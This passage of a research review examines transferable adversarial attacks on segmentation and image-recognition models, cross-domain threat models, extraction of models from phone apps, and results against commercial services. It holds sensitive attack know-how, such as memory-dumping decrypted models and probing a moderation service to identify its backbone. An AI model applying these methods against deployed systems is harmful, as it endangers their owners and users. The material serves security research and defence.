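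The training objective gives equal weight to two losses. The first, the mutual agreement loss, compares the clean features F_j and the altered features F'_j at each location j. A softmax turns both into distributions, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence D_JS measures how different these are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Over H × W locations, the generator minimises

$$L_{MA} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j} W_j\,\big(1 - D_{JS}(F'_j, F_j)\big), \qquad W_j = \cos(F'_j, F_j)$$

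The weight W_j concentrates the attack on locations that it has barely changed. For example, a location with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1 adds 0.81 to the sum, while one with a similarity of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.6 adds 0.08. Zhang and colleagues add the same term for a second altered image, made from a copy of the photograph with Gaussian noise added, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

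The second loss, the prototype obfuscating loss, requires the source dataset's ground-truth masks, which mark the pixels of each class. A class's prototype p^c is the average of the features over all its pixels in the image. If C is the set of classes in the image, n_c the number of pixels in class c, and K the number of ordered pairs of different classes, the loss is the sum of

$$L_{intra} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j \in c} \cos(F'_j, p^c), \qquad L_{inter} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c_1 \ne c_2} \cos(p^{c_1}, p^{c_2})$$

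Minimising L_intra makes the pixels of a class less similar to their own average, and minimising L_inter makes the averages of different classes more alike. In a street scene, the car pixels stop resembling each other, and cars as a group start to resemble the road. (The paper writes these formulas with the clean image's features, but those don't depend on the generator, so Zhang and colleagues presumably mean the altered image's.)

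Most of the attack's strength doesn't depend on the masks. Against a PSPNet trained on Cityscapes, the mutual agreement loss alone lowered mIoU by 47.1 points, and adding the prototype loss increased the drop to 55.4 points. The weights W_j mattered more than the prototype loss, since the full attack lowered mIoU by only 43.5 points when every location had equal weight.

These tests all used only Cityscapes, so they don't show whether the prototype loss also helps against a model trained on other data. It may help less there, because the prototypes represent the source dataset's classes. Zhang and colleagues say the cross-domain results are weaker because none of their losses is independent of the domain.

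### Three tasks in one form

GenSeg can also attack models for two related tasks. Instance segmentation outlines each countable object separately and ignores the surroundings. Panoptic segmentation does the same but also labels the surroundings, such as road and sky. To cover all three tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe the correct answer as a set of binary masks for each class:

| Task | Masks for three cars on a road | Score |
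|---|---|---|
| Semantic | One for all the cars, one for the road | mIoU |
| Instance | One for each car | Average precision (AP) |
| Panoptic | One for each car, one for the road | Panoptic quality (PQ) |

AP is higher when a model finds each object with an accurate mask and few false alarms. PQ combines how many segments the model finds with how well their masks fit.

### Scoring an attack when the label sets differ

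An untargeted attack is easy to score even if the source and target datasets have no classes in common, because scoring uses only the target dataset's labels. If the attacker trained a generator on Pascal VOC, for example, researchers can pass a Cityscapes test photograph through it, give the result to a Cityscapes model, and compare the prediction with the photograph's label map. The mIoU covers the 19 Cityscapes classes, and Pascal VOC's 20 classes are not used after training.

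Scores are harder to compare between target datasets because the clean scores differ. ADE20K has 150 classes and is difficult even without an attack, and the PSPNet in the GenSeg tests has a clean mIoU of only about 41 on it. mIoU falls by 13.1 points on ADE20K and 23.3 points on Cityscapes, which makes the attack on Cityscapes look almost twice as strong. As a share of the clean score, however, the fall is slightly smaller on Cityscapes (29.9%) than on ADE20K (31.8%).

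Percentages don't remove every difference, since the number of classes and image difficulty also affect how fast a score falls. The cleanest comparison keeps the target model and test images fixed and changes only the attacker's training data.

### GenSeg within one dataset

Zhang and colleagues compare GenSeg with four iterative attacks (DAG, SegPGD, CosPGD and Prox), each run for five steps on three surrogates. The table gives the fall in mIoU on Pascal VOC. The third column shows the best result of any iterative attack whose surrogate differed from the target. Swin-T and Swin-S are transformer backbones.

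| Target | Clean mIoU | Best iterative attack | GenSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 32.8 | 53.5 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.4 | 34.0 | 47.9 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 30.5 | 53.3 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 78.7 | 26.1 | 51.8 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | 80.4 | 28.6 | 46.0 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 82.1 | 35.9 | 56.2 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-S | 82.5 | 14.8 | 50.1 |

GenSeg won by 14 to 35 points. It was about as effective against transformer backbones as convolutional ones, with the two Swin models losing 61% and 68% of their clean scores. This makes it much more effective against transformers than FSPGD, although FSPGD's figures are for Cityscapes.

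GenSeg's lead over the iterative attacks is less impressive because those attacks did unusually badly in this comparison. When Gu and colleagues used a PSPNet to attack a DeepLabv3 with the same ResNet-50 backbone, an ordinary iterative attack lowered mIoU by 71.6 points, from 78.2 to 6.6, at nearly the same budget. For the same pair of designs in the GenSeg tests, the best iterative attack lowered mIoU by only 26.3 points, and GenSeg lowered it by 53.3. The two teams' models may have been trained differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. GenSeg is still faster than the iterative attacks.

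The pattern was similar for the other two tasks on Cityscapes. GenSeg reduced the AP of four instance segmentation models by 64% to 71%, while for each model, the strongest iterative attack built on another model reduced it by 24% to 30%. For four panoptic models, GenSeg reduced PQ by 58% to 67%, compared with 15% to 24% for the strongest iterative attack. The iterative attacks' poor transfer is surprising because all eight models had ResNet-50 backbones. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to how differently the instance segmentation models work. Mask R-CNN, for example, detects an object and then segments it, while PolarMask traces its contour.

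### The cost of changing the dataset

For the cross-domain test, Zhang and colleagues trained generators on Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K and used each one to attack models trained on the other two datasets. Each row of the next table shows the fall in mIoU for a single target.

| Target | Generator trained on the target's dataset | On ADE20K | On Cityscapes or Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | 53.5 | 34.4 | 21.9 |
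| Pascal VOC, DeepLabv3 | 53.3 | 29.7 | 27.3 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | 55.4 | 35.6 | 23.3 |

Changing the dataset weakened the attack by 19 to 32 points. The Pascal VOC rows are more reliable, because the paper doesn't state the backbone of the PSPNet that produced the 55.4 result.

ADE20K was the best foreign source for all three targets and for a Cityscapes DeepLabv3. Its 150 classes include both objects and surroundings, so a generator trains on some of what matters in each of the other datasets. The number of training images may also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. When ADE20K models were the targets, they lost 28% to 34% of their clean scores. Zhang and colleagues report cross-domain losses of 23% to 47% for panoptic and instance segmentation.

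In these experiments, the choice of attack mattered at least as much as access to the target's dataset. The generator trained on ADE20K lowered the Pascal VOC PSPNet's score by 34.4 points, slightly more than the best iterative attack built on another Pascal VOC model. But those iterative attacks were weak, so outperforming them is not a demanding test.

The table of cross-domain results for semantic segmentation includes no rival attack. Zhang and colleagues rule out iterative attacks here, but they could have tested FSPGD, CDA and BIA, none of which needs a label map for the image. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell whether GenSeg's segmentation-specific losses help across datasets.

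### Did the surrogate's domain change?

GenSeg's surrogate is the frozen ResNet-50, which the paper's main text describes as "pre-trained" without naming the dataset. ImageNet is the usual choice. If GenSeg used it, the surrogate had not been trained on Cityscapes or Pascal VOC in either setting, and only the generator's training images and masks changed between the two settings.

The experiment would then resemble CDA's test with paintings, which was cross-domain only in the looser sense. Replacing the generator's training images lowered CDA's fooling rate by about 7 points on one classifier, much less than the 19 to 32 points of mIoU here. The two scores measure different things, but the gap suggests that a generator's training images may matter more when the target is a segmentation model.

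The main text doesn't give the target models' initial weights either. Segmentation networks commonly start with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, so shared pretraining may have helped the attack.

The claim that the cross-domain scenario is closer to real conditions is therefore only partly true. The generator uses no data from the target's dataset until it is given the photograph to alter, and an attacker can download the source datasets with their masks. But the attacker is assumed not to know the target's architecture, and in every cross-domain test of semantic segmentation the surrogate had the same architecture as the target's backbone.

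Within Pascal VOC, this match gave only a small advantage. The two ResNet-50 targets lost 70% of their clean scores, and the other five lost 57% to 68%. The advantage could be larger when the datasets differ and the models have less in common otherwise. A test on a Swin target would help to settle whether it is.

The experiment also trained each generator on a single dataset, whereas a real attacker could combine all the public ones. The experiment's limitations could therefore bias the reported figures in opposite directions.

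### Changing the task as well

Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator on Cityscapes with panoptic masks and used it against semantic and instance segmentation models trained on other datasets. The semantic models lost 16% to 26% of their clean mIoU. Two instance segmentation models, Yolact and PolarMask, lost 18% to 24% of their AP.

For the semantic models, it is possible to separate the effect of the new task from that of the new dataset, because the earlier test used a generator trained on Cityscapes with semantic masks against the same four targets:

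| Target | Fall with semantic masks | Fall with panoptic masks |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| Pascal VOC, DeepLabv3 | 27.3 | 16.7 |
| ADE20K, PSPNet | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| ADE20K, DeepLabv3 | 12.5 | 7.4 |

Changing the task appears to weaken the attack by up to 10.6 points. But according to GenSeg's formulas, the two kinds of mask should make no difference here. Both versions of Cityscapes have the same 19 classes, and the panoptic version only splits the countable ones into separate objects. That split doesn't affect GenSeg's prototypes, because each one averages over all the pixels of a class, whether they belong to one car or three. The mutual agreement loss doesn't use masks. So the two generators should have had the same training objective.

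The difference may come from random variation between training runs, or from a training detail that the formulas leave out. If it is random variation, smaller differences elsewhere in the paper are uncertain too, including the 8.3 points that the prototype loss added. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much the results vary.

Zhang and colleagues believe GenSeg is the first attack on segmentation to cross domains and tasks, but its contribution is better described as the first extensive set of measurements of such attacks. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks Against Segmentation Models* (2022), which introduces attacks that remove, add or move labels in the predicted map, lists an evaluation across datasets among its contributions. Isolated examples of attacks that transferred from segmentation networks to object detectors date back to 2017.

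### Generators that never learned from segmentation data

A stronger test of whether an attack needs segmentation data is to train it without any. *Semantic Structure-Aware Generative Attacks for Enhanced Adversarial Transferability* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used generators trained on ImageNet photographs, with a VGG-16 classifier as the surrogate, to attack two Cityscapes models, the convolutional DeepLabV3+ and the transformer SegFormer. The dataset, task and architecture all changed. The table gives the mIoU after the attack at a perturbation budget of 10/255.

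| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.9 |
| CDA | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| LTP | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| BIA | 23.9 | 25.6 |
| FACL-Attack | 23.8 | 26.4 |

Each attack lowered both models' scores by more than 60% from their clean values. Jeong and colleagues describe the attacks' success on new tasks as low, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

CDA did best on average, although its loss relies on ImageNet class scores. BIA clearly outperformed CDA on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, but this advantage disappeared on Cityscapes.

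Jeong and colleagues also varied BIA's budget when they applied the attack, which allows a comparison with GenSeg at 8/255. The next table averages the results across the two segmentation models and, for comparison, across the bird, car and aircraft classifiers.

| Budget | Segmentation mIoU | Share lost | Classification accuracy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | | 90.9% | |
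| 2/255 | 69.3 | 6% | 90.2% | 1% |
| 4/255 | 55.6 | 25% | 87.4% | 4% |
| 6/255 | 41.9 | 43% | 78.7% | 13% |
| 8/255 | 32.4 | 56% | 65.0% | 29% |
| 10/255 | 24.8 | 67% | 51.1% | 44% |
| 16/255 | 10.8 | 85% | 24.9% | 73% |

At 8/255, BIA removed 56% of the segmentation models' clean score. GenSeg's cross-domain generators trained on Pascal VOC removed 30% to 33% of the clean score from Cityscapes models, and those trained on ADE20K removed 43% to 46%. This suggests that an attacker may not need a segmentation dataset, although the targets differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that BIA is the better attack. ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs may help an attacker more than accurate masks for a much smaller collection, and the segmentation models may also have retained features from ImageNet pretraining.

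Random noise probably explains little of the damage. Jeong and colleagues report no noise baseline for these models, but noise lowered mIoU by only 2.5 points in Song and colleagues' SegTrans tests.

Segmentation scores also fell at budgets that hardly affected the classifiers, partly because of how the two are measured. A classifier's accuracy falls only when the label for the whole image changes, while mIoU can fall as soon as some pixels change class, and pixels near the edges of objects are often classified by a narrow margin. The table therefore doesn't show that segmentation models are twice as easy to fool.

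Jeong and colleagues extend these generators by keeping two copies, a student that learns in the usual way and a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. An extra loss penalises the student when its early-layer features differ too much from the teacher's. This is meant to preserve the outlines of objects in those layers, so that later layers concentrate the perturbation on the objects.

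On Cityscapes the benefit was small. The addition lowered the mean mIoU under BIA from 24.8 to 23.4, and three training runs with different random seeds gave 23.0, 24.3 and 23.2. The worst run was only 0.4 points better than plain BIA. These figures come from the 2025 preprint, whose supplement includes a warning about errors to be corrected in a revision. The work has since appeared at a conference as *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (2026).

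### Attacks without a segmentation surrogate, and promptable models

An attacker can also do without a segmentation model but still depend on segmentation labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, replace the surrogate with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. They train it to generate images that fit a given segmentation mask y, and it can also generate images without one. From these two abilities they derive the gradient for the attack:

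$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The first term on the right is the direction that makes the image x more plausible given the mask, and the second is the direction that makes it more plausible in general. Their difference is the direction that makes the mask fit the image better. The attack computes this difference without a segmentation network and moves the image the opposite way.

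But the attack needs the correct mask for every image it alters, in a form the diffusion model has learned to use. An attacker with a street photograph and a diffusion model trained on Pascal VOC masks would face the same label mismatch as with an ordinary surrogate. GenSeg needs masks only for training, so it is better suited to a new domain.

Promptable models avoid the mismatch because they have no fixed label set. SAM3, an openly available model, segments whatever a text, point or box prompt indicates, so researchers can score an attack by comparing the mask for each prompt with the correct one. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) optimises a single perturbation on images from the SA-CO dataset and also tests it on other datasets. The perturbation works mainly by lowering the model's confidence that the requested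 object is present. With text prompts on SA-CO, it reduced the average mIoU of several promptable models to below 5%.

As with X-Transfer, only the attacked images come from different datasets, and here the attacker has access to SAM3 itself. A cross-domain attack would build the perturbation on a segmentation model trained on different data and then apply it to SAM3.

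## What can an outsider learn about a deployed vision system?

Most owners keep their training data private, so an attacker rarely has the exact dataset that the intra-domain setting allows. But outsiders can often learn more than the strict cross-domain setting assumes, including the label set, the input size and a likely starting model. For many phone apps, they can also get the weights.

### The argument for the cross-domain setting

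BIA (Zhang et al.), CDTA (Li et al.) and GenSeg (Zhang et al.) all call the cross-domain setting the more realistic one. CDTA reasons that owners "scarcely release their training data to the public", so an attacker can't train a surrogate on it. BIA argues more broadly that owners are unlikely to leak any relevant information about a deployed model, and that querying the model is expensive and inevitably alerts its owner. GenSeg gives no argument. None of the three papers cites data on deployed systems.

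There is good evidence that owners keep their training data private, but an attacker can still know something about the domain. For example, an attacker can know that a model labels street scenes, and even know its classes, without having any of its training images.

### What practitioners report

The best test of these claims is a survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in one of their own projects.

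| | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Submitting inputs | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing the outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

Li and colleagues are therefore right about training data, but the BIA team's objection to queries is weaker. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let outsiders submit inputs and see the results but kept the data and the model closed. About 16% allowed unlimited queries. An owner who allows queries can still watch for suspicious ones, but a few ordinary-looking images would hardly stand out. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs but not see the outputs. In the last case, an attacker gets no feedback and has to rely on transfer.

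Even closed training data can come partly from public sources. Among the respondents who kept their data closed, at least 42% used some public data, and 17% took at least half of their data from public sources, while 47.1% used none. An outsider who guesses the source can download part of a training set that its owner never released.

Grosse and colleagues partly support both sides. They call for more research on transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor the data, which is the setting cross-domain researchers study. But they also note that rough knowledge of the data may be enough, because an attacker on an image classifier may need only suitable images, not the ones the owner used. Their survey covers AI in general, not just vision, and they recruited partly through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages are only a guide.

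### Models taken from phones

Many vision models run on the user's own device, where the model's owner can't fully control access. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468 of them. They searched each app for model files and measured how random the bytes looked, since encrypted files look almost perfectly random. In 602 of those 1,468 apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app.

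For encrypted models, the researchers ran the app on a phone they controlled. An app has to decrypt a model before using it, so they copied the decrypted version from memory, usually just before the app released that memory. This gave them 18 different models, which between them appeared in 347 apps. Adding the unencrypted ones brings the total to 949 of the 1,468 apps, or 65%. (The paper also gives a figure of 66% for successful extraction from protected apps. Since 347 is only about 40% of the protected apps, the 66% presumably refers to a smaller group that the researchers tested.)

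The extracted models included commercial systems for recognising faces and identity cards. Sun and colleagues also counted 1,341 apps that used models on a remote server, but only 266 of these used them for vision, and none of the remote uses they found was critical to security. Developers preferred to run models on the phone for tasks such as checking that a camera is pointed at a live face, so an attacker could often copy the models most worth attacking.

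Many apps also shared models. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app, and one model for detecting live faces appeared in 81 apps. An image that fools a shared model has a good chance of working in every app that uses it.

These figures are old, and 77% of the apps with models came from a single Chinese store, but later work suggests that exposure is still common. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a newer tool, DeMistify, automatically extracts models from mobile apps and ran 82.73% of them. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, counting copies on different platforms separately. They found readable learned parameters in 368 of the files. They also converted 155 model bundles, which standard tools could not open, into a form that runs on an ordinary computer.

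Apple also reuses models across devices. Of the 102 model files that Agyemang and colleagues found in the Apple TV system, 86 matched a file in Apple's other systems, at least in their metadata. The 102 files include models for message filtering and battery prediction as well as text recognition and scene understanding, so the count doesn't show what share of vision models is exposed. The researchers told Apple about a crash and two leaks of internal information, and Apple replied that none of these crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report the readable parameters as a vulnerability.

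*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, reports that the contents of a model file include the weights, the network's structure, the shape of its inputs and outputs, and extra resources such as its labels. The code that resizes and normalises the image is elsewhere in the same app. Someone who unpacks the app can therefore learn the label set and the preprocessing, both of which the strict cross-domain setting withholds.

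An attacker with a complete working copy of the model could mount a white-box attack, but this requires gradients, which a copy that only runs the model may not provide. *THEMIS* (2025) explains that developers cannot convert a model in TFLite, the format used by nearly half of all apps with deep learning, back into the original TensorFlow model, and that Google restricts what TFLite models can do, partly to prevent attacks. Huang and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct the missing gradients. They also warn that many attacks on mobile AI depend on strong assumptions about deployment, so an extracted model is not necessarily vulnerable.

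None of this evidence applies to a model that stays on its owner's server.

### Finding the public parent

An attacker who can't get usable gradients from the target may still be able to find the public model it came from. In the practitioner survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune models made by others, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. Mobile developers have a strong reason to build on existing models, because training one from scratch is expensive. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes using pretrained models from TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection, as common practice. Some developers use these models without fine-tuning them.

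This gives the attacker a surrogate that shares the target's pretraining, which can help an attack a great deal even when the target's later training data is private. Huang and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate category and list five examples. In one, according to *NeuroDeX*, researchers compared models from Android apps with models on TensorFlow Hub to find related ones.

*Neural Lineage* (2024) studies the general problem of finding a fine-tuned model's parent among a set of public candidates. One method measures how similar the models are, and another trains a network to recognise parent–child pairs from their parameters or internal features. Both require access to the fine-tuned model's internals, so they would suit someone who has copied a model from a phone but can't compute its gradients, but wouldn't help against a service that returns only labels.

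An attacker targeting a closed service has to guess its backbone. The guess needn't be exact, because the attacker can use several popular backbones together as surrogates. The GenSeg team notes that semantic, instance and panoptic segmentation models generally combine a backbone with a task-specific head, so a good guess about the backbone is useful against all three. None of these studies measures how many deployed vision systems share a particular backbone. The survey's 48.1% includes every kind of AI model, and two companies that fine-tune public models may well use different ones.

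### Rebuilding the domain from outside

An attacker who knows where a system operates can collect new images from the same surroundings. For example, someone who wants to fool a camera at a car park could photograph the entrance at different times of day, label the cars, people and road with a public segmentation model, and train a surrogate on the result. The surrogate would have learned from a domain close to the target's, even though no data had leaked.

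This attacker roughly fits Li and colleagues' relaxed cross-domain scenario. The attacker may not need labels, because the surrogate in the "no-box" attack learns by reconstructing images from rotated versions, jigsaw puzzles and prototypes, so it can be trained on a small set of unlabelled photographs.

An outsider can only partly rebuild the domain. A public model's labels contain mistakes, and its classes may not match the target's. Some images, such as scans of a rare disease or pictures of faults inside a factory, are also much harder to collect than photographs of a car park. In these cases, an outsider can't easily replace the information in the owner's private data.

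Owners may also process images in ways that outsiders can't see. A phone app has to convert camera data into the format its model expects, and the details vary by device and app. An attacker who finds the resizing code in an app can copy that step, but the internal processing of an industrial camera is harder to discover.

Updates can make old knowledge of a model useless, but they don't always. Agyemang and colleagues describe several ways Apple can change a model, including downloads separate from the operating system and further training on the device. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no models, so these apps must download their models later. But four of the six message-filter files that Agyemang and colleagues took from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were identical to files still in use on iOS 26.1. Although a message filter isn't a vision model,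 this shows that a model can remain unchanged through many system updates.

### Should a test assume that the secrets leak?

Security engineers try to design systems that stay safe even if an attacker learns how they work. In cryptography, this is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that only the key should have to remain secret. By the same reasoning, the owner of a vision model should test it against an attacker who has the training data, however unlikely a leak is.

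Training data would make a poor secret key in any case. An owner can replace a leaked cryptographic key in moments, but replacing a leaked training set means collecting new images and retraining the model. The retrained model might still be vulnerable, because adversarial examples can transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images.

Attempts to hide a model's gradients are a partial precedent for withholding its training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven. Some defences appear to work only because they prevent standard attacks from finding a useful gradient, and the paper urges researchers not to rely on this. Withholding training data hides something different, but it also leaves the model's weaknesses in place.

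The opposing view is that worst-case tests reveal little about ordinary risk. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They want researchers to consider what an attack costs as well as whether it is possible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past an intrusion detector. That finding concerns network traffic, and attacks on vision systems could differ. For vision, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to real deployments, and notes that attackers have methods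 besides adversarial examples.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this view into a calculation. They compare an ordinary model that has accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on others. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive if

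$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = (1-A+z)\big(c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big)$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Robust models typically lose more than this 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build one.

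The break-even loss depends heavily on how much harm an attack does compared with an ordinary error. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even loss rises from 0.95 points of accuracy to 47.7. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a criminal moves the proceeds of a fraudulent loan out of reach. The same could be true of a driving system, since a single successful attack might kill someone.

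Whether an attack is intra-domain or cross-domain affects how realistic it is to assume that every attack succeeds. If only half of the attacked images fooled the ordinary model, the break-even loss at equal costs would fall from 0.95 points to 0.45. An owner who uses an intra-domain success rate when real attackers can only achieve a cross-domain one will therefore overestimate the benefit of a robust model. This is a reason to estimate ordinary risk separately when deciding how much to spend on preventing failures, but it does not refute Kerckhoffs's principle, because a worst-case test still shows how a model could fail.

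### Three systems, item by item

How much an outsider can learn depends on the system. The table goes through the list of knowledge items for three hypothetical systems: a segmentation model in a car, a segmentation model for CT scans in a hospital, and an online service that uses a model fine-tuned from a public backbone to remove forbidden images. The entries are judgements informed by the evidence above, not measurements of particular products.

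| What can an outsider get? | Car | Hospital | Image moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Perhaps, from a purchased car | Not without breaking in | No, they stay on the server |
| Architecture | Perhaps, if the maker describes it | Perhaps, if the supplier describes it | A reasonable guess |
| Training images | No, but similar street scenes are easy to photograph | No, but public scans exist | No, and some would be illegal to collect |
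| Label set | Most classes are easy to guess | Probably, from the product's description | Roughly, from the published rules |
| Starting weights | A reasonable guess | Uncertain, and there may be none | A short list of public candidates |
| Preprocessing | Hard to learn, since the camera is part of it | Partly | A guess at the image size |
| Images to attack | Photographs of the scene, but not the camera's exact frame | Only with access to the patient's scan | Yes, the attacker's own |
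| Queries | Only indirectly, by watching the car | No | A few, by posting images |

The attacker targeting the car knows the domain fairly well. A public Cityscapes model can label new street photographs with classes that any driving system is likely to need, such as road, car and person. The maker's classes may be finer and its cameras may produce different-looking images, so the attacker's dataset still won't be the same as the maker's. Buying a car might also give access to the computer that holds the model, although the evidence on model extraction comes from phones. The main obstacle is that the attacker can't submit an image file, because the car's camera takes its own pictures of the road. A perturbation of a few units per pixel, calculated for one photograph, has to survive being captured by that camera.

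The hospital system's domain is harder for an outsider to learn about. An outsider can download public CT scans and train a surrogate to label the same organs, but the hospital's scanners and patients may differ from those in the public data. The outsider can also be less sure that the surrogate and the hospital's model share pretraining, because developers can train networks for three-dimensional scans from random weights, as Malik and colleagues did for their experiments. This is close to the strict cross-domain setting, except that the outsider probably knows the label set.

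But the attacker also has to alter a scan after the scanner has produced it and before the model receives it. Anyone who can do that already has some access to the hospital's systems and might also be able to copy the model or change its output, which would be easier than computing a perturbation. A realistic test should account for what else an intruder could reach, which a strict cross-domain test leaves out.

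The moderation service looks like a cross-domain target because its owner keeps the training images, weights and exact classes private. But the attacker can choose a surrogate from a short list of public backbones, and the target may have been fine-tuned from one of them. The attacker also controls the image file, although the service may resize or compress it.

The attacker could also post images to help identify the parent. If the attacker builds one altered image on each candidate backbone and only one image gets through, the backbone used for that image is a good guess for the parent. A single success could be luck, so the attacker would need to repeat the test, and each removed image could put the account at risk. Once the attacker acts on the results, the attack is no longer a pure transfer attack.

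## How do transferred attacks fare against deployed systems?

Transferred attacks work against commercial systems, but not reliably. In a 2022 test of four image-recognition services, the average attack made a service miss the object in 6% to 23% of photographs, depending on the service. The driving tests described below used research models, mostly in simulators, and their results range from almost no transfer to nearly full control over a car's route. Much of this variation comes from how closely related the surrogate and target models were, and whether the attacker could observe the target and adjust the attack.

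### Four commercial image-recognition services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked the online services of Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu and Google without knowing the services' architectures or training data. Their surrogates were standard networks, such as ResNet and VGG, trained on about 5,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Some started from public ImageNet weights and others from random weights.

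Mao and colleagues combined the surrogates with nine attack algorithms, giving 180 settings. They used each setting to alter the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 images for testing object recognition. They made another 36,000 to test services that classify faces by gender.

Scoring the answers was harder than in a laboratory test, because a service returns a list of labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For one picture of a baseball, the list was "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. That answer isn't wrong, even though "Baseball" comes third. Mao and colleagues therefore decided by hand which labels counted as correct for each class, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They called an image misclassified if no correct label remained, and matched if the list included the wrong label the surrogate had given it.

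With ResNet surrogates, the average misclassification rate ranged from 6.4% to 23.2% depending on the service, and the average matching rate from 2.9% to 10.0%. Gender errors averaged 2.8% to 11.7%. These rates include any mistakes the services would have made on the clean photographs. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these rates, because they tested only a few classes and chose the correct labels themselves.

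A match also doesn't always mean that a targeted attack succeeded. One service had a matching rate of 9.7% but a misclassification rate of only 6.4%, so in at least a third of the matches, the service still returned the correct label.

The averages are for an attacker who picks a setting at random, and choosing a better algorithm helps. According to the paper's regression, the single-step FGSM would achieve misclassification rates of about 14% to 31% with surrogates trained from random weights.

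Mao and colleagues also tested a cruder method. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, and repeated this up to 1,000 times per image until the surrogate made a mistake. They then sent the result to the services. Misclassification rates ranged from 16.5% to 39.1%, and on each service the rate was higher than the regression's estimate for FGSM.

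Mao and colleagues conclude that the total size of a perturbation matters more than the largest change to any pixel. Total size, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), correlated with misclassification at more than 0.8, while the largest change correlated at no more than 0.41. But large perturbations may simply make a photograph harder to recognise, whether or not the surrogate misclassifies it. A comparison with random noise that had not been screened using a surrogate would show how much of the effect is transfer.

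### Laboratory findings that failed to carry over

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from earlier laboratory work.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part: the surrogate's wrong label appeared in 3% to 10% of cases |
| A higher limit on the change to each pixel helps | Held in part: total size mattered more |
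| Simpler surrogates work better | Failed: a medium depth worked best |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed: no architecture was consistently best |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two raw class scores helps | Failed: the gap in probabilities was a better guide |

The result on simpler surrogates is less contradictory than it looks, because Demontis and colleagues defined complexity by how irregular the surrogate's loss is, while Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. The evidence for a best depth is thin. Among the VGG surrogates, the 16-layer network raised misclassification by 7.8 points compared with the 11-layer one, but the 13-layer and 19-layer networks made no difference. The increase at 16 layers could be peculiar to that one trained network.

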